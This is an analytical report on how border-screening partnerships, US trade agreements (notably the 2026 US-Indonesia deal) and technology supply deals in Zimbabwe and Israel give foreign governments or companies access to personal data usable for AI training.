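### Objections and replies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises the EU institutions on privacy, gave its opinion on the mandate in September 2025. It largely supported a common framework, since each country would otherwise have to bargain alone. But it warned that the agreement would set a precedent as the EU's first to share personal data on a large scale for another country's border control. In its press release, EDPS (2025) called for strictly excluding the EU's own migration and asylum systems, requiring a specific justification for each query, and giving people access to American courts regardless of citizenship.

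The drafts meet the demand about EU systems, at least formally, because they cover only national ones. Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws* argues, however, that nothing in the April draft stops a country from consulting Europe-wide databases. Lund and Berthélémy accept that EU systems are out of scope but point out that a country could still share information it had copied from them into a national database. Their reading seems more accurate, because the draft requires bilateral agreements to name specific national systems.

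The draft does less to meet the EDPS's demand for access to the courts. It requires "effective administrative and judicial remedies" but leaves each side to decide what these are. The US Judicial Redress Act gives EU citizens some rights over their data, but only over data that governments transferred to deal with crime, so it wouldn't apply to border screening. The draft lists privacy and civil liberties boards among possible American oversight bodies. Statewatch notes that President Trump has dismissed the three Democratic-selected members of the main one, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

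Statewatch's broader complaint is that EBSP queries can concern any threat to public order, whereas the EU shares airline passenger records with the United States only to fight terrorism and serious crime. The Commission's new wording partly addresses this by requiring a serious risk. The mandate and the April draft differ more on later use of the data. The mandate allowed later use against irregular migration, serious crime and terrorism, in the context of border control, while the April draft allows it in criminal investigations generally, with no threshold of seriousness.

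Statewatch, along with Lund and Berthélémy, also objects that the draft's ban on discrimination lists sex, ethnic origin, religion and other grounds but omits political opinion. They fear that American officials could pick out travellers who have criticised US policy online. The list is only illustrative, so the omission does not permit political targeting, but a traveller who suspected such targeting would have little to rely on in challenging it.

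The Commission has replied in general terms that the September text has robust safeguards in line with EU law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If the Commission is wrong, the EU's Court of Justice could strike the agreement down on the European side, as it has twice done with arrangements for transferring data to the United States. The two governments could not take each other to court, because the April draft leaves all disputes between them to consultation.

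### Countries outside the EU talks

The United Kingdom and Australia are both in the Visa Waiver Program and face the same requirement and deadline, without a bloc to negotiate for them. DHS officials reportedly told members of the European Parliament in 2022 that Britain was already taking part, though the Home Office would not give details. Britain had also worked with DHS on an earlier visa project. The United States has not published the partnerships it has signed, so outsiders can't compare their terms with those the EU obtained.

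DHS (2022) describes a separate programme in which some poorer countries that built biometric systems with US help use the American database, IDENT/HART, as their repository. DHS then holds the records and does not need to query another government for them. For AI training, this is much closer to a bulk transfer than an EBSP is.

According to one claim, the United States also sought real-time links to the database behind the Ghana Card, Ghana's national identity card. Ghana, which rejected a US health agreement, is not in the Visa Waiver Program. If true, the claim would suggest that the United States wants identity data from countries outside the program. It should count as unconfirmed unless Ghana's data protection regulator or an official text supports it. Even then, "real-time links" could mean anything from checking one card number at a time to having access to the whole register.

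### What the access offers an AI developer

An EBSP provides only query access. American officials can search only for a particular traveller, and the cap limits how many they can check, so they couldn't copy the Portuguese police database to train a model. They would, however, accumulate search results, with a name, perhaps a photograph and sometimes a risk assessment for each match.

These photographs would add little to face recognition, since the United States already has far more. IDENT contains multiple records of the same people from different dates. According to Biometric Update's *DHS wants more than biometrics in US-EU data sharing agreement*, US Customs and Border Protection also signed a one-year contract in February 2026 with Clearview AI, which collects face images from the internet and held more than 50 billion of them by June 2024.

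The risk assessments could be more useful because each one pairs what American officials knew about a traveller with another government's judgement of him. A developer could use such pairs to train a model that scores travellers, but they would include few ordinary travellers because American systems choose whom to query. The EDPS has also warned that national police files can contain arrest records and intelligence about people whose cases the authorities never pursued. A model trained on these data could learn to treat an old, untested suspicion as a sign of danger.

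The April draft contains no clause on training AI models and does not mention the AI Act, although the mandate required compliance with it. Any limit on such training would have to come from the purpose clauses, which allow both sides to use the data to verify identities, screen individuals, and for compatible purposes. DHS could argue that building a better screening tool is compatible. The EU could reply that the draft concerns decisions about particular people and forbids processing that is "excessive or overbroad". DHS's 2012 privacy assessment, *PIA for IDENT*, lists "testing, training" among the database's uses, but nothing indicates that this means training AI.

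The Commission originally proposed banning decisions made without human involvement. The April draft bans them only when they have significant adverse effects on someone, and even then allows them if a side's own law authorises them and the person can obtain human intervention. American law would therefore determine whether software alone could refuse a European traveller. EU states face a stricter rule on airline passenger data. In 2022 the Court of Justice barred them from using self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review.

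The right to human intervention may also be hard to use. Lund and Berthélémy point out that travellers will generally not know that a machine made the decision, and the draft lets the authorities meet their duty to inform people by publishing a general notice.

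## What trade agreements say about data and source code

The health agreements and the biometric partnerships give American officials access to records that another government holds. The US trade agreements mostly concern data that companies hold, and they require the partner government to let American companies send those data abroad. Companies often hold such data in bulk, the form best suited to AI training.

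The clearest example is the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) that the United States and Indonesia signed on 19 February 2026. Its text is in the World Trade Institute's treaty database (WTI, *Indonesia*, 2026). Indonesia wanted lower tariffs on its exports to the United States, which were worth $31 billion in 2025 (Antara News, *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal*, 2026). In July 2025 President Trump agreed to charge 19 percent on Indonesian goods instead of the 32 percent he had threatened (Shofa, 2025). In return, Indonesia made a long list of promises, several of them about data.

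### The clauses on moving data

Article 3.2 commits Indonesia to ensure that data can move electronically "across trusted borders with appropriate protection for the conduct of business". The agreement doesn't define trusted borders or appropriate protection. The words "for the conduct of business" limit the purpose very loosely, since a company could describe almost any commercial use of data this way.

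An equally binding annex of specific commitments is more precise. Its Article 3.2 requires Indonesia to provide certainty about moving personal data to the United States by recognising it, under Indonesian law, as a country with adequate data protection. This adequacy recognition is a legal finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to be sent there. The annex sets no deadline for it, although it sets deadlines for other promises, such as two years for joining several intellectual property treaties.

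The recognition would cover personal data of every kind, from a shop's delivery addresses to a telemedicine app's patient files. When the two governments announced the framework in July 2025, the Indonesian law firm ABNR pointed out in *The Data Deal* that the public documents did not specify which types of personal data it would cover. The signed text doesn't either. Indonesian law treats medical records, biometric information and criminal histories as more sensitive than names or marital status, but the annex makes no such distinction.

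Two other clauses restrict data localisation rules, which require data to be stored or processed inside the country. Indonesia may not restrict US insurers from keeping data abroad. It also may not require companies to process data in Indonesia, "particularly in the financial space", as long as its authorities have immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the information. The word "particularly" suggests that this applies beyond finance, but the clause is in an article about payment networks, so Indonesia could argue for a narrower reading.

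The annex also stops Indonesia from making American platforms support local news organisations through paid licences, profit-sharing or sharing user data. Critics say this conflicts with a 2024 presidential regulation on platforms' responsibilities towards journalism, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty media control* (2026). The state therefore couldn't require a platform to give an Indonesian newspaper data about its own readers, though the platform could send that data to the United States.

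All of these obligations fall on Indonesia. In the digital trade section, the United States does not promise to recognise Indonesia's data protection or to keep allowing data transfers to Indonesia.

### Data that companies move and data that governments hand over

In July 2025 the Indonesian government defended the data clauses by saying that it would transfer only commercial data, not citizens' personal data, but the annex explicitly refers to personal data. Communications and Digital Minister Meutya Hafid gave a more careful defence in May 2026, telling parliament that there was "no transfer of population data by the Indonesian government to the United States government" (Oktafian, 2026, *Communications Ministry denies sharing citizens' data with US*).

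Hafid's denial is consistent with the text of the ART, which gives nobody access to Indonesia's population register or hospital records. It only limits the state's power to stop a company from moving data the company already has. Under the health agreements, by contrast, a ministry gives American officials logins to its own systems or reports from them.

Some clauses require Indonesia's government to give the United States export control data on American-origin goods, so that US authorities can spot suspicious transactions. It must also provide information on subsidies to manufacturers when the United States asks in writing. This information is about companies and shipments, so it would be of little use for training a model about people.

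Giving an American company access to data can also give the US government access. In *Between Trade and Trust* (2025), Fikri Adib Rianto of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia notes that section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other surveillance powers let intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' data held by US companies. These powers apply wherever the company stores the data, so moving a server from Jakarta to Virginia may add little to what the agencies could already obtain. The concern therefore applies to any reliance on American platforms, and data localisation offers only limited protection against it.

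### Adequacy recognition as a trade concession

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 sets three conditions for sending personal data abroad, which a company must work through in order. Penasthika (2026), in *Cross-Border Personal Data Transfers*, explains them:

1. The destination country must protect personal data at least as well as Indonesian law does.
2. If it doesn't, the company must ensure that adequate and binding protections are in place, for example through a contract with the recipient.
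3. If that isn't possible either, the company needs the consent of the people concerned.

Recognising US data protection as adequate would let companies send any data covered by the decision to the United States without special contracts or consent, though they would still need a legal basis for collecting and using the data.

After the July 2025 announcement, an Indonesian citizen tried to stop this in court, arguing that data transfers to countries such as the United States should require an international agreement approved by parliament. The Constitutional Court rejected the petition on 19 January 2026, a month before the signing. It held that data transfers are an administrative and technical matter for the executive. The exporting company must check whether the destination protects data adequately, and a data protection authority must supervise.

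That authority did not exist when the court ruled, and the government had not finished the regulations on how to assess a country. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that Indonesia had published no list of adequate countries. Indonesia thus promised the United States a favourable finding before it had a body to make one or criteria for doing so.

Hafid told parliament that the United States would still have to go through a formal assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which already commits Indonesia to the outcome. The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, in its *Indonesia Client Update* (2026), reads the clause as requiring Indonesia to recognise the United States. If an assessment found American protection inadequate, Indonesia would have to overrule its own assessors or break its promise, though it could postpone that choice because there is no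 deadline.

Rianto called the decision premature in October 2025 and recommended pausing it and relying on standard contracts in the meantime. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. It has separate statutes for areas such as healthcare, credit and children's data, along with varying state laws, and several states that host large data centres have no general privacy law. The risks Rianto lists include unauthorised use of data in AI training, political profiling and targeted advertising.

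The EU also recognises the United States as adequate, but on stricter terms. Its finding covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. These companies certify that they follow a set of privacy rules, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces compliance. Europeans can take complaints about surveillance to a special review court, and the EU can suspend the finding if the United States breaks the terms. The Indonesian annex contains none of these safeguards, but it does not prevent Indonesia from asking for them when it writes the recognition.

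The government responds that little will change. In an Antara News report (2026), Hafid says that data have long flowed abroad through international platforms and that the agreement gives the practice a clearer legal basis. Haryo Limanseto, spokesperson for the Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs, adds that clear rules will attract investment in data centres and cloud services. Hafid is right about existing practice, but this means the privacy gap Rianto describes already exists, and the recognition would make it harder to close. Limanseto's point is weaker, because a company that is allowed to keep its data abroad has less reason to build a data centre in Indonesia.

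### One platform's logs

Suppose an American video platform records what its Indonesian users search for, watch and skip, and sends the logs to servers in Virginia. The company wants to train a recommendation model on them, and perhaps a general-purpose model too.

Indonesian law still applies to the logs after they leave Indonesia. According to Penasthika, it covers processing anywhere in the world that has legal consequences in Indonesia or affects Indonesians abroad. The transfer must also meet one of the three conditions. Until Indonesia formally recognises American data protection as adequate, the platform must either make that judgment itself, which would be risky without official criteria, or use a contract or consent.

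Training is a separate use of the data and needs its own legal basis. Indonesia's law largely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so a platform could ask for users' consent in its terms of service, or argue that it has a legitimate interest in improving its recommendations. Legitimate interest would be a weaker basis for a general-purpose model, because a person who watches cooking videos is unlikely to expect the platform to use the logs to train one. No Indonesian authority or court has settled the matter. The ART doesn't mention AI training. It doesn't authorize the use, and it leaves Indonesia free to forbid it as long as the rule doesn't discriminate against American companies.

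American law would add few limits. None of the sectoral statutes that Rianto lists generally covers the viewing habits of adults, and state privacy laws mostly protect residents of that state. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the platform broke its published privacy policy, so in the United States the wording of that policy may protect an Indonesian user more than any statute.

Enforcement is the weakest part. Indonesia has no data protection authority, so no specialised regulator can ask the platform what it trained. Penasthika found no Indonesian court case about a cross-border data transfer. Indonesia has not joined the Hague convention on gathering evidence abroad, so an Indonesian court would struggle to obtain the platform's records or seize its assets in Virginia.

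Indonesia can also take the more drastic step of blocking a service. In 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal and the games store Steam because they had not registered with the government. A platform with many Indonesian users would take that threat seriously, but a regulator has to know about a violation before it can make the threat, and outsiders cannot easily detect training.

In practice, the platform can probably train on the logs if its terms of service are broad enough, and nobody is yet equipped to enforce the Indonesian law that applies.

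### Source code and inspection by regulators

Companies guard their source code, the text that programmers write to make software work, because a competitor could copy it. Some governments have demanded it as a condition of entering their market. Article 3.4 bars Indonesia from requiring Americans to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Indonesia also may not make them buy or favour a particular technology.

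The clause has two exceptions. It doesn't apply to government procurement, so a ministry buying software can still ask to see the code. Regulators and courts can also require a company to preserve its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", but they must protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

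This works fairly well for ordinary software. If a lending app seems to refuse people from one province, a regulator can open an investigation and demand the code that calculates the scores, but it cannot require every lending app to file its code before launch.

AI models fit the exception for regulators less well. What a model does depends mostly on its weights. Programmers don't write the weights, so they are probably not source code, and it is doubtful that they count as an algorithm expressed in source code. But they could well count as "proprietary knowledge". If so, Indonesia could not make companies hand over their weights as a condition of entering the market, and it is unclear whether the exception would let regulators demand them.

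A government that wants to test models before release could still require a company to let government inspectors query the model without receiving a copy. If Indonesia did this, the company might object that this is access to a technology, and Indonesia could reply that trying out a product is not access to the knowledge behind it. Indonesia could also demand the weights while investigating a company already in the market, arguing that this is not a condition of doing business. No dispute has tested either argument.

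### Agreements with other countries

Two further clauses concern Indonesia's dealings with third countries. Article 3.3 requires it to communicate with the United States before signing any digital trade deal that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Under Article 5.3, if Indonesia signs a free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises those interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end the ART and reimpose the reciprocal tariff set in April 2025.

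The agreement doesn't define essential US interests. According to Antara News' *Indonesia lobbies US for lower Section 301 tariffs* (2026), Indonesia is pursuing trade deals with the EU, Canada and the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. Washington could object to some of these more than others.

Neither clause gives the United States a veto. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, says the same of the equivalent clauses in Malaysia's agreement, which it reads as requiring only discussion before a decision. That is legally correct, but a government that expects a higher tariff if it ignores the discussion is not entirely free to decide as it likes. Article 5.3 also adds less than it seems to, because either side can end the Indonesian agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. It mainly serves to warn Indonesia which kind of decision would prompt the United States to leave, and this also affects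 Indonesia's freedom to join other countries' AI rules.

### Malaysia, Cambodia and the older agreements

The United States signed similar agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia on 26 October 2025. Comparing WTI's *Malaysia* and WTI's *Cambodia* with the Indonesian text shows how much each government negotiated.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers for business | "with appropriate protection" | "with appropriate protections" | "free transfer", no mention of protection |
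| Before a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential US interests | communicate with the US | consult the US | consult the US |
| Exceptions to the source code clause | regulators and courts; procurement | regulators and courts; procurement; critical infrastructure; private contracts; changes needed to comply with the law; financial stability | regulators and courts |
| If a rival trade deal harms US interests | US may end the agreement and restore the April 2025 tariff, if consultations fail | same as Indonesia | US may end the agreement |
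| Notice needed to leave | 30 days | 180 days | six months |

Malaysia got the most room to regulate. Its exception for critical infrastructure would let it examine the software that runs a power grid without first opening an investigation, and a footnote confirms its right to regulate in the public interest. But Malaysia also agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay a contribution, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. It agreed as well to repeal or permanently suspend a directive that made internet providers route DNS traffic locally. DNS lookups turn a web address into a machine's address, so they form a record of the sites people visit.

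Indonesia's agreement is the most explicit of the three about personal data, because the digital trade sections of the other two lack its commitment to adequacy recognition. Cambodia's is the least detailed on data, and under it the United States alone judges whether another trade deal undermines the agreement.

American negotiators have sought data clauses since at least 2004, when the United States signed a trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. The agreement lets companies use public telecommunications networks to move information across borders. *Dominican Republic*, an entry in a European University Institute database, nevertheless classes the country as having made no binding commitment to open data transfers, presumably because the clause is about access to networks.

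The modern form of these rules came with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States negotiated and then left in 2017. The remaining members kept its data chapter in the CPTPP. Each member must allow companies to transfer information, including personal information, across borders for their business, but may restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy objective if the restriction is not arbitrary and goes no further than necessary. The source code clause covers only mass-market software. Malaysia is a member, and its exceptions in the ART for private contracts and legal compliance resemble the CPTPP's.

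The USMCA, in force between the United States, Mexico and Canada since 2020, is stricter. Its rule and exception for data transfers are similar, but it bans data localisation outside financial services, with no public policy exception. Its source code ban also covers algorithms, and its exception for regulators is almost word for word the one in the Indonesian agreement.

The ARTs differ from the CPTPP and the USMCA in two ways that matter more than the wording. The older agreements bind every member equally, while only Indonesia makes promises about data transfers in its ART. The older agreements also allow an independent panel to decide disputes, whereas under the Indonesian ART, a country that believes the other has broken the agreement may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The United States would most likely impose a tariff.

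The EU takes a different approach to personal data. Its 2020 agreement with the United Kingdom bans several forms of data localisation but lets each side protect personal data, including by restricting transfers, as long as its law provides general ways to transfer data. The EU makes adequacy decisions outside its trade agreements. The separation is partly formal, since the EU recognised Japan as adequate nine days before their trade agreement took effect in 2019. But it meant that the EU could withdraw the recognition without breaching the trade agreement, whereas Indonesia would breach the ART if it withdrew its recognition of the United States.

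The ARTs also restore a policy that Washington had partly dropped. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support at the World Trade Organization for proposals on free data flows and source code, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. The United States had concluded ten ARTs by August 2026, according to the technology industry association CCIA, whose *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) suggests that they could become a template for future negotiations.

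### What is in force

On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The main thing the United States had offered Indonesia was a lower rate on those tariffs, which the ruling removed altogether. The ruling also weakened the threat in Article 5.3, since the United States could no longer use emergency powers to restore the April 2025 rate.

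The administration has since rebuilt the tariffs on other legal grounds. A temporary tariff expired in July, as Juwita (2026) reported in *Indonesia braces for new trade measures as US temporary tariff expires*. On 24 July the United States imposed new tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices, on countries that it believes do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Goods from Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia face a 10 percent tariff, as do those from some countries without an ART, such as Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The rate for China and many others is 12.5 percent. At that point the agreement appeared to give Indonesia little beyond exemptions for particular products, which Jakarta was trying to keep.

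The agreements may soon matter more to US trading partners. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative proposed further tariffs on 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) gives a ceiling of 18 percent for Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia, one point below the rate Indonesia had negotiated. Vietnam's rate would be 35 percent, or 20 if it concluded an agreement, and India's would fall from 25 to 17. The tariffs would not take effect before a public hearing in January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). If the plan goes ahead, the United States will again be offering lower tariffs in exchange for agreements that, judging by earlier ones, are likely to contain data clauses.

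Indonesia's agreement takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they choose. It sets no deadline for ratification. In August the government aimed to finish the process this year (Ariesta, 2026, *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen*). Antara News still called the agreement "proposed" in October. On 1 December, when the trade minister met American negotiators in Jakarta, his ministry was still preparing to implement it (Indonesia Tribune, 2026, *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions*). Even if the two governments notified each other in the first week of December, the 90 days would end in March 2027.

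Malaysia's position is less clear. In March 2026 a Malaysian minister caused confusion by declaring its agreement "null and void" after the Supreme Court ruling (*The Diplomat*, cited by the Indonesian law firm Makarim in *Between Strategic Opportunities and Economic Anxiety in the U.S. Indonesia Trade Deal*). The remark doesn't end the agreement, because termination requires written notice and a wait of 180 days. CCIA still listed it among the concluded agreements in August, and the United States has since proposed the same tariff ceiling for Malaysia as for Indonesia.

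Indonesia has no treaty duty to recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection until the agreement takes effect. Until then, an American platform sending its logs out of Indonesia is in the same legal position as before the signing.

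## Data obtained through technology supply and investment deals

A company that builds or runs a government's computer system can often reach the data in it, even if the government never agreed to share any. For example, a ministry that buys a camera network usually needs the supplier to repair and update it, and the supplier's engineers need access to do that work. The health, visa and trade deals state what one government must provide or allow, but a supplier can gain access through its work and may be able to copy data because the contract doesn't forbid it.

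### From the loan to the training data

Zimbabwe's dealings with Chinese companies illustrate how this can happen. The best overview is by Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality*, an academic study that draws on documents and on interviews and surveys with ten Zimbabwean professionals. The full sequence would run like this:

1. A state lender or the supplier covers the cost. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, lent Zimbabwe the money for a $98 million broadband programme, under which the Chinese company Huawei built two data centres for the state telecoms operator TelOne. Suppliers also give equipment away, as the Chinese companies Hikvision and CloudWalk reportedly did with face recognition cameras.
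2. The supplier installs the system. Its engineers configure the software and usually create the first administrator accounts.
3. The government signs a contract for maintenance and updates, because it rarely has staff who can do this work.
4. Engineers log in remotely to fix faults. An account for restarting a server doesn't need to show any images, but a database administrator can usually copy everything.
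5. The supplier reuses the data to improve its product, which it can then sell back to the same government as an upgrade. It could even train a model on the customer's own servers and take home only the new weights, so a ban on exporting images might not stop it.

The early steps don't lead automatically to the later ones. A bank that lends money for a data centre gets no data from it, and a government that manages user accounts carefully can let engineers into its systems without showing them personal records. In Zimbabwe, the loans are fairly well documented, but it is not well documented which data the suppliers can see and reuse.

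### CloudWalk and Zimbabwe's faces

CloudWalk is a face recognition company based in Guangzhou. Yicai Global's *Chinese Academy of Science CloudWalk to Export AI Technology to Zimbabwe* reports that Zimbabwean officials attended a signing ceremony at its headquarters on 26 March 2018, and describes cooperation in finance, security and aviation. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* calls the signed document a "strategic cooperation framework agreement" and reports that CloudWalk would help set up a national face database. Such agreements usually set out broad intentions and leave prices and duties to later contracts.

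The text remains unpublished. Two months after the ceremony, the media-rights group MISA Zimbabwe wrote in its *Digest* (2018) that details of the agreements Zimbabwe had just signed in China were "sketchy". Travers reports that the government consulted neither the public nor parliament.

The claim that Zimbabwe would provide facial data in partial exchange for technology comes from the press and the US government. In July 2018 the magazine *Foreign Policy* reported that Zimbabwe would send CloudWalk data on millions of black faces to help train the company's technology, according to a summary by an Indian think tank, CCAS's *China- Security companies ingress Africa*. The US Treasury later described this as a requirement of the agreement when it added CloudWalk to a list of Chinese companies in which Americans may not invest. The blog Prophecy Update (2025) reproduces the Treasury's passage,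 which does not cite the agreement's text.

The motive is plausible because face recognition systems trained mainly on white and East Asian faces make more mistakes with black faces, and a company that fixed this would have an advantage in African markets. Yao Zhiqiang, a CloudWalk research director, told the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that the technology for recognizing Asian faces differs considerably from that for black faces.

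Whether Zimbabwe sent any data is much less certain. Travers writes that domestic and international media have confirmed a transfer of "huge amounts of biometric data", but one of the three sources cited is the *Foreign Policy* article, which described faces that Zimbabwe was going to send. Travers also takes Yao's interview to mean that CloudWalk was already training on Zimbabwean data. According to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, which summarises an interview Yao gave the same newspaper, the company was training on images it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database. A media and surveillance researcher told Travers that the use of Zimbabwean data for training had been speculation but that evidence was now emerging. The researcher did not identify the evidence.

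Later reports conflict. Zimbabwe Independent's *Surveillance to consolidate political power* reports that the agreement stalled when the government learned that facial data would go to China and asked for a discount. If that is right, the government knew the data had a price and tried to bargain over it. The headline of Biometric Update's 2022 article *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* suggests that the company already had the data, but the article reports only that CloudWalk was "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. On either account, CloudWalk did not have the full database four years after the signing.

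It is also hard to find a product that came out of the deal. In January 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well software could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. CloudWalk came first on one of six datasets and second on three, and it also led the ranking for masked faces, according to a Chinese broker's note, Huajin Securities' *新股专题覆盖:云从科技* (2022), but nothing links these results to Zimbabwe. More useful evidence would be CloudWalk's error rates on African faces before and after 2018, compared with those of rivals that had no such deal.

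CloudWalk has not prospered either. Its revenue fell from about 1.08 billion yuan in 2021 to about 501 million in 2025, when it lost 556 million, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). The company may still have gained something from African face data, but these results count against the idea that the deal gave it a commanding position.

### Pfizer and Israel's vaccination figures

The agreement that Pfizer signed with Israel's health ministry on 6 January 2021 is much easier to assess, because the ministry published most of it within two weeks. Pfizer was already selling Israel its Covid-19 vaccine under a contract that committed both sides to share information about the vaccine's use. The *Real-World Epidemiological Evidence Collaboration Agreement* (2021) set a schedule for that sharing. Its stated aim was to find out whether vaccinating a certain share of Israel's population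 would lead to herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that the virus stops spreading.

Every week the ministry was to send Pfizer counts of:

- confirmed cases, symptomatic cases and deaths;
- hospitalisations, severe or critical cases, and patients on ventilators;
- people vaccinated, in total and by age and other demographic groups;
- cases by age and other demographic factors.

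These data are aggregated. If the ministry had split each of eight weekly counts into twenty groups, a year's transfers would have totaled about 8,300 numbers. That would be enough to fit a forecasting model but not to predict one patient's outcome.

The contract's general definitions are looser than the schedule. "Project Data" means any de-identified data that the ministry provides, and the two sides could agree on further analyses of subgroups, so they could have moved towards sharing individual records. The definition of identifiable information limits this, because it includes records without names if someone could still identify the person by reasonable means or from public information. The lawyers Ravia, Hammer and Shoval (2021) explain in *Israel Discloses its Agreement with Pfizer* that Pfizer must return and delete any identifiable data it receives by accident.

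Pfizer may keep everything else, even after the agreement ends. A confidentiality clause, which also remains in force, bars each side from using the other's confidential information for its own benefit outside the project. But the clause exempts public health data that the ministry compiled for the project, which probably includes the weekly totals. Much of the same information already appeared on the ministry's website every day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What exactly is Health Minister sharing with Pfizer*. Another company could have trained a very similar forecasting model without a deal.

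It is open to interpretation whether Israel received its early vaccine supply in exchange for data. Globes' *Israel publishes Pfizer vaccine data deal details* describes an exchange in which Pfizer gave Israel priority and promised doses as fast as the country could use them. *Israel releases data-sharing deal with Pfizer*, an AFP report in Business Recorder, notes that the published text does not set out the terms of any trade of data for doses. In it, each side guarantees that what it provides is "in no way based upon the value or volume of purchases". Israel also paid $47 per vaccine, about double what most countries paid, according to CTech's *Responding to calls for transparency, Israel publishes contract of data-sharing vaccine deal*. Money and data probably both helped. Pfizer had its own reason to deliver early, because a study of herd immunity needs a country that vaccinates quickly.

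Pfizer and its partner BioNTech got the evidence they wanted within weeks. In March, BioNTech's *Real-World Evidence Confirms High Effectiveness* (2021) announced that Israeli data showed the vaccine working well against the then-dominant B.1.1.7 variant. This evidence was valuable, but it concerned a vaccine they already sold rather than a new product, and the published terms do not mention training AI models.

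The ministry also kept its own data and the right to publish them. In July, as the delta variant spread, its figures reportedly showed a steep fall in the vaccine's protection against infection, although protection against serious illness fell much less (Odenheimer, 2021, *Israel data reportedly shows drop in efficacy of Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine*, Bloomberg). The ministry might have found it harder to release this result if it had handed control of the data to its supplier.

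### Who can reach the data in Huawei's systems

Huawei's projects in Zimbabwe are larger than CloudWalk's and have clearer financing. Besides the broadband programme, the Export-Import Bank provided $71 million for Huawei to expand the network of the state mobile operator NetOne. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, says that in 2020 Zimbabwe's finance minister gave Huawei a complete tax exemption, backdated to 2009.

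In February 2021, President Mnangagwa opened a National Data Centre in Harare, which Zimbabwe completed with help from the Chinese government. According to Travers, the state is linking the centre to the databases of public institutions and important companies, including data from surveillance systems. Huawei consultants reportedly advised on digitising birth and identity records so that names, ID numbers and photographs could be linked to the centre. Face recognition software could then identify people on camera.

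None of this establishes that Huawei can see the data. The contracts are not public, and a human rights advocate told Travers that the procurement process and the purpose of the technology are both unclear. Earlier research that Travers cites found that even within Zimbabwe it is often unclear who collects the camera footage, and city councils and security forces reportedly claim joint ownership of it. Travers also calls the evidence that Huawei and Hikvision export data unclear. A data protection professional thought that footage was "likely to be exported to China or accessible to the manufacturers", but this was an expectation and not a report of actual export or access.

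Even the existence of some projects is disputed. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that the government spent $20 million in 2020 on the first phase of a $100 million police camera network with Huawei, but Travers notes that Huawei contests this. Reports also conflict on how much of the camera system works. By 2020, Zimbabwean courts had not publicly convicted anyone using evidence from the cameras.

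Lighthouse Reports' *False Promise of Biometrics* puts the cost of Huawei's face and number plate recognition system in Uganda at $126 million. Its findings on Uganda mainly concern the state, which it accuses of using biometric tools to watch politicians, journalists and human rights defenders. These findings are serious, but they don't show that Huawei receives the images.

Jili (2022), in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, finds no robust evidence that Beijing and the companies coordinate a plan to spread surveillance, though Chinese public money does support these exports. The city of Guangzhou, for example, gave CloudWalk a grant for its Zimbabwean project. An audit could settle the narrower question of who has access to the data by listing the administrator accounts, checking the login records and measuring what data leave the network. Without an audit, Zimbabweans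 must rely largely on their government's assurances.

Investors can be in an even stronger position than suppliers because they may own the site and the cameras. Mulk International is developing a $500 million "cyber city" in Zimbabwe with face recognition cameras. Its chairman promised that nobody would tamper with residents' data or violate their privacy, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt faces criticism over biometric surveillance project for new smart city*. Nompilo Simanje, a lawyer at MISA Zimbabwe, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the cameras would inevitably collect facial data. Zimbabwe has had a data protection law since 2021, but a human rights lawyer told Travers that the state was unlikely to enforce it against China.

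### What the suppliers gained

| | CloudWalk in Zimbabwe | Pfizer in Israel | Huawei's networks in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the data | the government; accounts of a transfer to CloudWalk conflict | the health ministry, which sent Pfizer weekly totals | state bodies; Huawei's access is unknown |
| Training as a stated purpose | reportedly, in an unpublished agreement | no; the purpose was to study the vaccine's effect | none known |
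| Usable product from the data | none traced | evidence about an existing vaccine | none known |

Of the three suppliers, only CloudWalk reportedly asked for data to train AI, and only its customer reportedly had second thoughts about handing the data over. CloudWalk was also collecting its own images in the meantime, so the government's database may have been useful but not essential.

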